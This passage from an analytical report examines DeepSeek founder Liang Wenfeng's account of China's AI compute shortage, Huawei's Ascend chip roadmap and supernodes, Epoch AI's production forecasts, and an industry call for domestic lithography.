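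Liang said a company would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model with 800 billion active parameters. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000, or 8% of the number required. That requirement excluded the chips researchers need for experiments before the main training run.

DeepSeek may since have found many more chips. *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, an article on the Russian technology site Megaobzor, reports that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 Ascend 950s for a single data centre, which would be 80% of Liang's requirement. But the article cites no source, and it describes the chips as intended for inference.

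### Why a tenfold larger model needs a hundredfold more compute

A model ten times the size might seem to need ten times as much compute. It usually needs far more, and a rule of thumb explains why:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the chip performs per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the chip multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Parameters that are inactive for a token require almost no arithmetic, so the rule counts only the 49 billion that V4-Pro uses for each token, not the full 1.6 trillion.

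Training a model ten times larger on the same text takes ten times as many operations. But developers normally also give a larger model more text, because otherwise they waste much of the extra capacity. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, training takes a hundred times as many operations.

The table gives an example with illustrative token counts, since Liang gave none. The times are based on the assumptions that each Ascend 950 can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the peak that Megaobzor gives for calculations with 8-bit numbers, and that a third of this capacity goes into useful work.

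| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Time on 200,000 chips | Time on 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 10 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 20 hours | 10 days |
| 800 billion | 10 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 days | 3.5 months |
| 800 billion | 100 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 12 weeks | almost 3 years |

Twelve weeks is a plausible length for a large training run, so Liang's figure of 200,000 chips is at least reasonable. With 16,000 chips, the same run would take so long that the model would be out of date before training finished. Real runs would be slower in every case, since chips fail and large clusters lose more time to communication than small ones.

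It is harder to assess Liang's statement that DeepSeek could not afford such a run even if it spent all its new money on compute. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed for Huawei, 200,000 chips would cost $4 billion, a little over half of what DeepSeek had raised. The rest would have to cover buildings, networks, electricity and all the experiments. He may well have been right, but money was not the tightest limit, since DeepSeek could have paid for far more than 16,000 chips if Huawei had been willing to sell them.

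The rule gives the cost of a larger model but not how much better it will be, and Tang Jie had warned the January panel that the improvement might be small. Large models are also expensive to run, and one of the investors pointed out to Liang that this made a model with 800 billion active parameters hard to offer to customers. China's disadvantage in models can therefore be much smaller than its disadvantage in compute, though the compute gap may still determine who first finds out whether larger models are worth having.

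### What Liang's own answers leave unexplained

Liang's claim that compute explains everything fits badly with some of his other answers. The Low Down, a newsletter by the Singapore consultancy Momentum Works, translated part of the question-and-answer session. An investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of text. Liang said the gap there lay mainly in high-quality annotated data, meaning examples that skilled people have written or checked. He said American companies had started earlier, while Chinese ones had been working on it seriously for only about six months. He thought China could deal with the problem within a year, and that neither money nor chips would speed this up.

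In another answer, he said that DeepSeek could not afford to label data on the American scale because expert work costs as much in China as in the United States. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data themselves. His two answers differ on whether money would help, but both describe shortages other than chips.

Liang could reply that American companies started earlier because they had more chips and capital, both of which he mentioned. Compute would then be the original cause of the gap, but more chips would not remove it now. An investor deciding what to fund would care more about how to close the gap than about what caused it.

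Liang did not think that his most important research problem depended on chips either. He believed that the way to AGI was continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training ends. Nobody had found a method that worked, and he said that looking for one needed ideas and very few chips, so DeepSeek encouraged everyone to think about it and had no need to divide resources between projects. This is close to what he had told *Waves* about originality, but it differs from Lin Junyang's account of research at Alibaba, where a shortage of compute limited which experiments the team could run. Both may be right, because thinking of an idea takes little compute but testing it at full scale takes a great deal.

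China also spreads its chips among many companies. Liang told the investors that the United States had perhaps three companies building the most advanced general models, while China had far too many, all doing much the same work. He expected three or four to survive. If ten Chinese companies each have only enough chips to train a medium-sized model, none can train a large one alone, though together they may have enough chips to do so. Mergers would therefore help, as would importing more chips.

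His audience may explain some of the change since 2024. When Liang spoke to *Waves*, he was not seeking investment, and his hedge fund had 10,000 A100s, so he could treat originality as scarcer than compute. In 2026 he was asking investors for money, which could pay for more compute. But he also told them that their entire contribution was too small to train a model of the largest size, which he would not have done if he only wanted to please them.

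### The case for doing without Nvidia

Despite the shortage, Liang was optimistic about Chinese hardware. According to Zhang, he considered Huawei's newest supernode, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, and expected most of the remaining software problems to disappear within a year. The main constraint was how many of the systems Huawei could make. In Zhang's account, Liang also called the price comparable. In GameStar's version, the Huawei system might cost 50%, 100% or even 200% more, but Liang did not think this mattered.

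Many readers got the opposite impression. The most widely shared remark was that Huawei needed four chips to replace one of Nvidia's and was two years behind. *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언*, on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, argues that people who shared the remark left out the rest of the passage, in which Liang promised to make up the difference with software and to support Chinese chips.

The software problem concerns kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Kernels written in CUDA work only on Nvidia's chips, so a company that switches to Huawei has to replace them. Liang gave three reasons this was becoming less of an obstacle. AI models can now write much of the code. Companies are adopting chips designed specifically for AI, which depend less on the software built up around CUDA. Programmers can also use TileLang,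 a Python-based language that is not tied to one company's chips.

In TileLang, the programmer describes the calculation, and a compiler fits it to a particular chip's memory and processing units. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek cut one widely used attention kernel from more than 500 lines to 80. According to the transcript, the resulting code loses only 1% to 2% of performance, though Zhang mentions this figure when discussing inference, not training. Zhang describes the language as DeepSeek's own, while OhmyNews credits a team at Peking University and presents DeepSeek as an enthusiastic user.

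Liang cited DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company had trained partly without Nvidia's software, as proof that developers could work without CUDA. But V3 still ran on Nvidia's chips, so it is weak evidence that the same approach works on Huawei's.

Better evidence came after the meeting, when DeepSeek released versions of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September, along with Ascend support for TileLang. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes this as an exchange, since Huawei needs a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek needs more compute than it can buy. After testing an Ascend 950 themselves, Shan and Patel called Huawei's software mature and predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use it by 2028 or even 2027. Liang had said in 2024 that Chinese chip designers lacked a technical community around them, and DeepSeek now seems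 to be providing part of one.

The most detailed evidence about training comes from Shenzhen. In June the city's government announced that a team had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, the generation before the 950. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, described the team as led by Huawei. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper that followed in July, lists the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on its title page but not Huawei.

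The team took the finished V4 models and trained them further on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. V4-Pro's average score on four tests in the field rose from 70% to 77%. The chips' efficiency during training is more relevant to Liang's argument. With the publicly available software, only 11.67% of their theoretical speed went into useful work. The team raised this to 34.22% by reorganising how the chips shared the work and rewriting many kernels. Training on Ascend chips was therefore possible in mid-2026, but a customer without such a team would have wasted nearly 90% of their theoretical speed.

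The paper also reports that ordinary matrix multiplication, the bulk of the arithmetic in most models, ran close to the chip's limit. But communication between chips took up 52% of total processing time in the initial setup. V4's unusual attention design caused further delays because its kernels spent most of their time moving data, leaving the arithmetic units idle.

Some of the results support Liang's belief that AI can write the missing code. The team built an AI agent to tune Ascend kernels, and it doubled the average speed of 14 of them. The largest speedup was almost twelvefold, in a kernel that had been badly structured. On the difficult attention kernels, the gains were between 9% and 24%. Nvidia's engineers can use such agents too, but the agents help a latecomer more because it has more code left to write.

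Other results suggest that using a portable language still slows code down. Several kernels were originally written in Triton, an older language with a similar purpose to TileLang. When the team rewrote four of them in Huawei's own programming language, two ran about seven and a half times faster and the other two about twice as fast. TileLang may do better than Triton on Huawei's chips, but a loss of 1% to 2% would be a very large improvement on these results, and no comparable measurement of TileLang in training supports that figure.

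DeepSeek's own purchases also suggest some caution. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allocated more chips to bigger internet companies. Liang told the investors that those companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", apparently meaning chips banned by export controls. He said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese hardware industry, so its purchases are not a strong recommendation of the chips. The investors seem to have had doubts too, and asked about training on Chinese chips more than about any other subject.

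Production capacity is also a significant obstacle. Liang's 200,000 chips would be about 13% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei could equip one laboratory for a very large run if it made other customers wait. Supplying the whole industry would be harder. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese memory production to grow fast enough for Huawei to match Nvidia's output by 2030. Even if the software were ready within Liang's one year, most Chinese developers would still be short of chips.

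### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

If DeepSeek had already trained V4 on Huawei's chips, that would settle much of this argument, but the company has not said which chips it used for pre-training, the first stage of training, which usually takes most of the compute. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Huawei said that its chips were used for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. That could mean a large part of pre-training or a small amount of work at the end.

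Headlines that called V4 "Huawei powered" or "tailored for Huawei chips" did not make clear whose chips it was trained on. Both phrases could also describe a model that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's chips and then adapted so that customers could run it on Huawei's. The Shenzhen project does not settle the question either. One of its stages is called continued pre-training, but it began with models that DeepSeek had already finished. Feng (2026), who reported on the project in June in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

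Reports about DeepSeek's next model, V5, suggest that V4 was more likely trained mainly on Nvidia chips than on Huawei's. On 3 November the Chinese financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, citing several people in the supply chain, reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) carried the same report in English. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) likewise describes the plan as a possible move from inference to full training. The plan would probably not have made news if DeepSeek had already done most of V4's training on Huawei's chips.

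DeepSeek might not need many more chips for this plan. By the rule above and the same speed assumptions, its original 16,000 Ascend 950s could train a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens in about three weeks. A successful V5 could therefore show that Huawei's hardware and software are good enough for pre-training without bringing DeepSeek any closer to a model with 800 billion active parameters.

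## Huawei's account of its AI chips

Liang's plan to do without Nvidia depends on Huawei making enough chips and linking them well enough that the weakness of each chip matters little. Huawei's leaders concede that each chip is weak, but they make far bolder claims about the machines they build from many chips. Since September 2026, they have also admitted that they cannot make enough chips.

### Ren on weak chips and surplus computing power

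In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export controls. Asked about the warning in the *People's Daily* in June, Ren Zhengfei conceded that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind. He said that Huawei was only one of many Chinese chip companies and that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. Fortune (2025) took this as a caution against reading too much into the company's recent successes.

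He also said that Huawei made up the difference by using, in Schneider's translation, "mathematics to compensate for physics, non-Moore's to compensate for Moore's", and clusters to compensate for single chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Huawei's manufacturers cannot match that pace, so the company looks for improvements elsewhere, such as algorithms that need less arithmetic and networks that join more chips.

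Ren acknowledged in November 2025, at a meeting with the winners of an international programming contest, that better mathematics can take years to reach a chip. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei's Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*, he said a 22-year-old Russian engineer had invented an algorithm that could significantly speed up the multiplication circuits in AI chips. Huawei had not adopted it because the company had spent six or seven years on its existing design, which was still not in mass production, and could not change the architecture again.

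At the same meeting, a doctoral student from Princeton asked how Huawei planned its strategy when key components were restricted. Ren answered that computing power would eventually be "overabundant, not insufficient". He said Huawei could keep adding supernodes at a steady rate, but demand might not grow as steadily. He did not say when the surplus would come, or why uneven demand would fall short of supply rather than exceed it.

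Demand for AI chips has so far exceeded supply. In September 2026 Huawei estimated that Chinese users and companies consumed about 500 trillion inference tokens a day, and it expected daily consumption to reach quintillions by 2030, at least a 2,000-fold increase. Another Huawei leader, Xu Zhijun, told reporters that month that global supply of AI chips would not meet demand until about 2029, and that China might take longer, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长* (2026). Ren's remark is better read as advice than as a forecast of Huawei's sales, because he was encouraging young theorists not to worry about resources.

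### The Ascend roadmap

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, set out the company's chip plans in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He said mainland China would trail in chip manufacturing for "a relatively long time", so Huawei had to design its systems around the processes it could use (Xu, 2025). Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reported that he gave journalists the same explanation that day.

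He announced the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028, with arithmetic speed doubling each time. The 950 comes in two versions that share a logic die. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for prefill and for recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for decode and training.

The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, as planned. In September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR forward to the third quarter (*Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*, 2026).

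Huawei also changed some of the specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Chips can use 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers. Fewer bits allow more operations per second but make each number less precise, so developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference. The 960PR should now reach 8 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, twice the original plan. For the 970, Huawei raised the 4-bit target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS but lowered the 8-bit target from 4 to 3.6. The revised chips will therefore be much better at inference than Huawei first promised, but no better at 8-bit training.

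It is harder to tell how many of the new supernodes Huawei has delivered. Xu had promised the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips, by the end of 2026. Huawei said in September that the system was already in large-scale commercial use. But the version it exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, and Tom's Hardware could not establish which version customers were using. Xu told reporters that tests of the 950DT had gone well and that he expected many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

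Huawei has sold many of its older supernodes. Deployments of the Atlas 900 A3, which links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips and is the basis of CloudMatrix 384, rose from over 300 in September 2025 to over 1,000 a year later. A thousand full-sized systems would contain 384,000 chips.

### How many generations behind?

The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, using the same number format within each row. Each ratio is Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's, so a ratio below 1 means Huawei's figure is higher. All speeds are theoretical peaks.

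| Huawei chip | Nvidia chip | Format | Arithmetic, PFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C (2025) | H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 0.78 and 0.99 (ratio 1.3) | 128 and 80 (0.6) | 3.2 and 3.35 (1.0) |
| 950DT (late 2026) | H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 1 and 1.98 (2.0) | 144 and 80 (0.6) | 4 and 3.35 (0.8) |
| 950DT (late 2026) | B300 (2025) | 4-bit | 2 and 13.5 (6.8) | 144 and 288 (2.0) | 4 and 8 (2.0) |
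| 950DT (late 2026) | Rubin (late 2026) | 4-bit | 2 and 35 (17.5) | 144 and 288 (2.0) | 4 and 22 (5.5) |
| 960DT (early 2027) | Rubin (late 2026) | 4-bit | 4 and 35 (8.8) | 288 and 288 (1.0) | 9.6 and 22 (2.3) |

Ren's estimate that Huawei was "one generation" behind was fair when he made it in June 2025. Huawei's best chip, the 910C, came close to Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia had moved on by one generation, to Blackwell. But the H100 was already three years old, and Ren was describing the gap when Huawei could use foreign parts, as it did in the 910C.

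By the end of 2026, Huawei's chips were at least two generations behind Nvidia's. The 950DT has more memory than the H100 but half its 8-bit speed, and Nvidia has released Blackwell and Rubin since the H100. The 950 is somewhat faster than the 910C for training in 8-bit numbers, but in Epoch AI's common unit it counts as 0.51 of an H100 and the 910C as 0.79. One reason is that the 950's logic dies are much smaller. Another is that the 910C cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed.

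The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that some analysts are more generous and consider the 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has 141 GB, slightly less than the 950DT. The chips' arithmetic speeds are equal only if the 950 uses 4-bit numbers and the H200 uses 8-bit ones. That comparison is reasonable for inference with a model that works well at 4 bits, since the H200 has no 4-bit hardware, but it is a poor one for most training.

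Liang Wenfeng's estimate that four Ascend 950s replace one Nvidia chip referred to the GB300, which combines the B300 with Nvidia's own processor. In the table, the B300 has twice the memory of a 950 and 6.8 times its 4-bit speed. Liang was talking about training, however, for which 8-bit speed is more relevant. Nvidia's specifications list about 5 PFLOPS for the GB300 at 8-bit, five times the speed of a 950. His estimate was therefore close, though slightly favourable to Huawei. It would be much too low for Rubin.

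### How a supernode makes up for weaker chips

Developers can divide a model among many chips, but the chips then have to exchange results constantly. Each chip in one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, but the speed falls to 100 between racks. Nvidia's software therefore keeps the heaviest communication within a rack where possible.

Huawei extends the fast network between chips across many racks. CloudMatrix 384 gives each of its 384 chips 400 gigabytes per second, less than half of what each chip gets in Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system provides 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 180 for the Nvidia rack according to Nvidia's specifications, so Huawei needed 5.3 times as many chips to get 1.7 times as much arithmetic. Huawei already had this machine when Ren said that the company's results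 matched the state of the art, and he was right about peak arithmetic in a single system.

Large supernodes are especially useful for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's. These models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. With more chips, each chip stores and runs fewer experts, so its limited memory speed matters less. The chips exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so low latency matters more than very high bandwidth.

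Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot let all 8,192 chips in the Atlas 950 communicate at full speed at once, as the chips in CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack can. Huawei instead connects them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups linked through further switches. Data travelling between distant chips has to share the upper layers and may have to queue. The link speed Huawei advertises is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach its destination more slowly. The system Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, the size of a single group, so it did not demonstrate the links between groups, which are the hardest part of the design.

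The full machine's performance will depend on how well programmers can keep heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show this, such as how much data can pass between the two halves of the system at once. Its own simulations suggest that a cluster of 100,000 chips would use its theoretical speed 2.75 times as efficiently if it were built from supernodes of about 4,000 chips instead of ordinary servers of eight. That is a good argument for supernodes in general, but it does not show how much better Huawei's system is than the 72-chip racks that Nvidia's customers can already buy.

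### What a supernode costs

Nvidia's current racks use copper cables inside, which are cheap and reliable but work only over short distances. Huawei has to connect distant cabinets with optical fibre, and the modules that turn electrical signals into light use power. For the Atlas 960E, a supernode of up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, Huawei says an ordinary design would need 48,000 of these modules, almost 12 per chip. Instead, it uses 5,500 larger optical units of its own, mounted close to the chips, and says this saves over 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. The network alone can therefore use a lot of electricity, but this matters less in China, which has plenty, than it would in the United States.

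Systems with more parts also have more failures. If each chip failed on average once every five years, a rack of 72 chips would have a failure about every 25 days, a system of 384 every five days and one of 8,192 every five hours. Optical modules and switches can fail too. A failure need not stop the whole machine if software can detect it and move the work to a spare chip, so Huawei has put a lot of effort into this. Xu said its network could detect a faulty optical path and switch to another within about 100 billionths of a second. Huawei claims the Atlas 960E will be available 99.8% of the time, which would leave about 17 hours of downtime a year.

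The most serious drawback of supernodes for Huawei is the number of chips they need. Epoch AI expects the company to make about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, enough for only 39 full Atlas 950 systems. A supernode makes better use of scarce chips when a job needs them to work closely together, but it does not reduce the number required. The Atlas 960E may partly be a response to this problem, since it should match the 8-bit computing performance of an Atlas 950 with half as many chips.

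### The claim that the Atlas 950 is 6.7 times as powerful

In his 2025 speech, Xu compared the Atlas 950 with the NVL144, a rack that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. He said Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many chips, 6.7 times as much computing power and 15 times as much memory.

The arithmetic is correct for 8-bit numbers, but Huawei's advantage is smaller for 4-bit inference. The Atlas 950 should reach 16 EFLOPS, while 72 Rubin chips at 50 PFLOPS each would provide 3.6 EFLOPS, so Huawei's system would be about 4.4 times as powerful.

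But the comparison of chip counts makes Huawei's chips look more powerful relative to Nvidia's than they are, because it counts Nvidia's dies and Huawei's packages. Nvidia named the NVL144 after its 144 dies, which come two to a package, and later renamed it the NVL72. Huawei's 8,192 chips are complete packages, each of which also contains two logic dies. The Atlas 950 has 114 times as many packages as Nvidia's rack, so each Nvidia package is about 17 times as powerful as one of Huawei's.

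Xu was also comparing very different amounts of equipment. The Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres, while seven Nvidia racks would exceed its computing power. Those seven racks would have slower links between them and would not work as a single machine, so Huawei has an advantage in some jobs. For many other jobs, a customer would care more about each installation's total price, electricity use and useful output.

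Xu also predicted that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful supernode for several years. But five months before the speech, Google had announced a system linking 9,216 of its own Ironwood chips. Google says this system reaches 42.5 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, more than five times the speed of the Atlas 950. The two systems may suit different jobs because Google arranges its network differently, but Google's is clearly larger by Xu's own measure.

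### Why Huawei cannot meet demand

In September 2026, Xu told reporters that Huawei could not meet even Chinese demand and so had no plans for a large expansion abroad. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that he urged suppliers to produce more, and faster. The price of a 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000 (about $12,000), and quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months.

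Xu also said that Ascend probably had a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia, but gave no figures. He is almost certainly right. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Huawei and Nvidia each had about 40% of the market in 2025, and predicted that Huawei would have 50% and Nvidia 8% in 2026. Nvidia reported that its licensed H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than $890 million. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips over the whole year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

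Huawei's market share is weak evidence of its chips' quality, however, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted what Nvidia can sell. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Xu argued for buying Ascend because the supply of Chinese accelerators was assured, though he conceded that they were less powerful than imported ones. Customers were already waiting for chips, so he meant that no foreign government could cut off the supply, not that it was plentiful.

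Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could make in 2026 by adding up the memory available for them. Each version of the Ascend needs a particular kind of memory, so each source can be treated separately. Epoch AI then converted the chips into H100 equivalents, and the last column applies its conversion rates to each row.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
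| 950PR | slower memory, not true HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's expected output, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Foreign HBM supports over 40% of Huawei's total, and Chinese HBM about 14%.

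The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply China, and treated any revenue above their normal level as smuggled HBM. It then assumed that this memory sold for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it went to Huawei. The distributors' revenue might have risen for other reasons, and the figures might miss other smugglers. But smuggled memory is a small enough share of the total that even a large error would not change the total much.

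### The forecast to 2030

To see what Huawei could make once its stockpile of foreign memory is gone, Epoch AI also compared Nvidia with a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM, and separated the gap into two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the compute gap is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold because CXMT plans to expand HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000. But Nvidia's chips will also have improved and should provide 9 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's. The compute gap would then be about 100-fold, with Huawei making around a million H100 equivalents a year.

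Memory is therefore the main limit now, but Huawei's chips would still be weak if it had enough. Epoch AI tested this with deliberately generous assumptions. If smugglers brought Huawei ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. If China increased its HBM production 18-fold between 2026 and 2030, Huawei could make between 12 and 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

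The gap is smaller in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, mainly because TSMC leads SMIC in transistor density. Huawei can use more silicon in each package to compensate, but Nvidia is doing the same. In the longer term, Huawei plans to rely on LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans to use the technique in Ascend chips from 2030.

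Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small. If 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres worked, the same density of defects would leave 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with 1% or 2% of the large ones, before counting any failures in joining them. Heat is also a bigger problem for AI accelerators, which use hundreds of watts, while a phone chip uses about 10. Nvidia is expected to stack its own logic dies in 2028, using a more advanced process.

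### Why other production estimates differ

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed two million. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises much lower figures from Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources expected up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 chips because each of Huawei's current chips needs two dies.

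Bloomberg's sources also expected 600,000 of those chips to be 910Cs, which leaves dies for only 200,000 others. Epoch AI expects over a million of the 950 series alone. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR. Epoch AI relied on a later report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them, whereas Bloomberg's sources described Huawei's plans to reporters in 2025, before the 950PR went into production.

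Huawei's revenue provides a check on Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 that year, which works out to about $9,400 per chip. At the same average price, the $12 billion that Huawei expected for 2026 would mean about 1.3 million chips. This is only a rough check, because prices and the mix of products have changed and companies sell some chips the year after they make them. But it gives no reason to think that Epoch AI's estimate is much too low.

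Estimates based on the capacity of the factories that make logic dies can be far higher. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of the 950's. If half of them worked, 10,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for over four million chips a year. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its production of advanced wafers to 100,000 a month within two years. Geopolitechs cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei had three factories of its own under construction, which together could produce more than SMIC's existing lines of the same kind. Anyone who assumes that these plans will succeed and that there will be enough memory for every chip will expect millions more Ascends than Epoch AI does.

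Huawei's experience suggests that logic chips are scarce too. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a type of memory that CXMT can already mass-produce. If HBM were the only obstacle, Huawei could make enough 950PRs to meet demand, but it can't. According to 虎嗅网, the Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has said that China's advanced factories cannot meet the needs of phones and AI chips at the same time. HBM probably limits how many chips Huawei can make for training and decode, while competition for factory capacity limits the 950PR.

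### What the faster roadmap changes

Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic would reach 17.5-fold in 2027, the ratio between Rubin and Huawei's 950, but it made that forecast before Huawei moved up the 960's release. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio will be 8.8, or 6.25 for inference with the 960PR. Nvidia's next improvement, Rubin Ultra, has reportedly been delayed to 2028. The gap between the two companies' best chips may therefore be no wider in 2027 than it was before Rubin arrived.

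Whether Huawei is also closing the gap in years depends on the number format. Epoch AI did not expect it to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, until the 970 in late 2028, a delay of about four years. The 960PR should now have the 4-bit speed that Huawei had planned for the 970, which would cut the delay to less than three years. At 8 bits, though, the 960 will only match the H100, five years after Nvidia released it. Asked how Huawei's technology compared with that of its rivals, He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, said she did not know who would move faster.

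While HBM supply limits production, switching to the 960DT would reduce the total computing power Huawei can sell. Each 960DT needs 288 GB of HBM, as much as three of the 96 GB 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei is making in 2026. Those three chips together provide 3 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic, and one 960DT provides 2, so the same amount of HBM would yield a third less computing power. Customers would, however, get more memory bandwidth from each chip and need fewer chips.

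The 960PR could help more. Its memory bandwidth is only a quarter of the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei will again use slower memory that is easier to obtain. Epoch AI had seen no sign in the earlier roadmap that Huawei would continue this approach after the 950PR. If Huawei does continue it, the company could supply more inference chips without waiting for Chinese HBM, as long as it can get enough logic dies.

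## The chip industry's 2026 call for a Chinese lithography maker

Huawei cannot get enough logic dies, and Chinese factories print the most advanced ones on machines imported from ASML. At the January panel, Yao Shunyu said China had to fix lithography before it could lead in AI. Two months later, senior figures in the chip industry made the same point in much more detail and asked the government to help create a Chinese ASML.

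### What the authors asked for

*Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole chip industry and recommends policies for 2026 to 2030, the period of China's 15th Five-Year Plan. It appeared in *Science and Technology Review*, a journal affiliated with China's national association of scientists and engineers. Wang Yangyuan, the first author, co-founded SMIC and is a professor at Peking University. The other 12 authors include the heads of three large companies: Zhao Jinrong of Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment; Chen Nanxiang of YMTC, which makes flash memory; and Liu Weiping of Empyrean, which makes chip design software.

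The journal dates the article to 13 February. According to Reuters' *China's Chip Bosses Urge Policy to Create 'China's ASML'* (2026), it went online late on 4 March, the day before the government presented its new five-year roadmap. That was too late to change the roadmap, but officials still had to turn its general goals into programmes and budgets.

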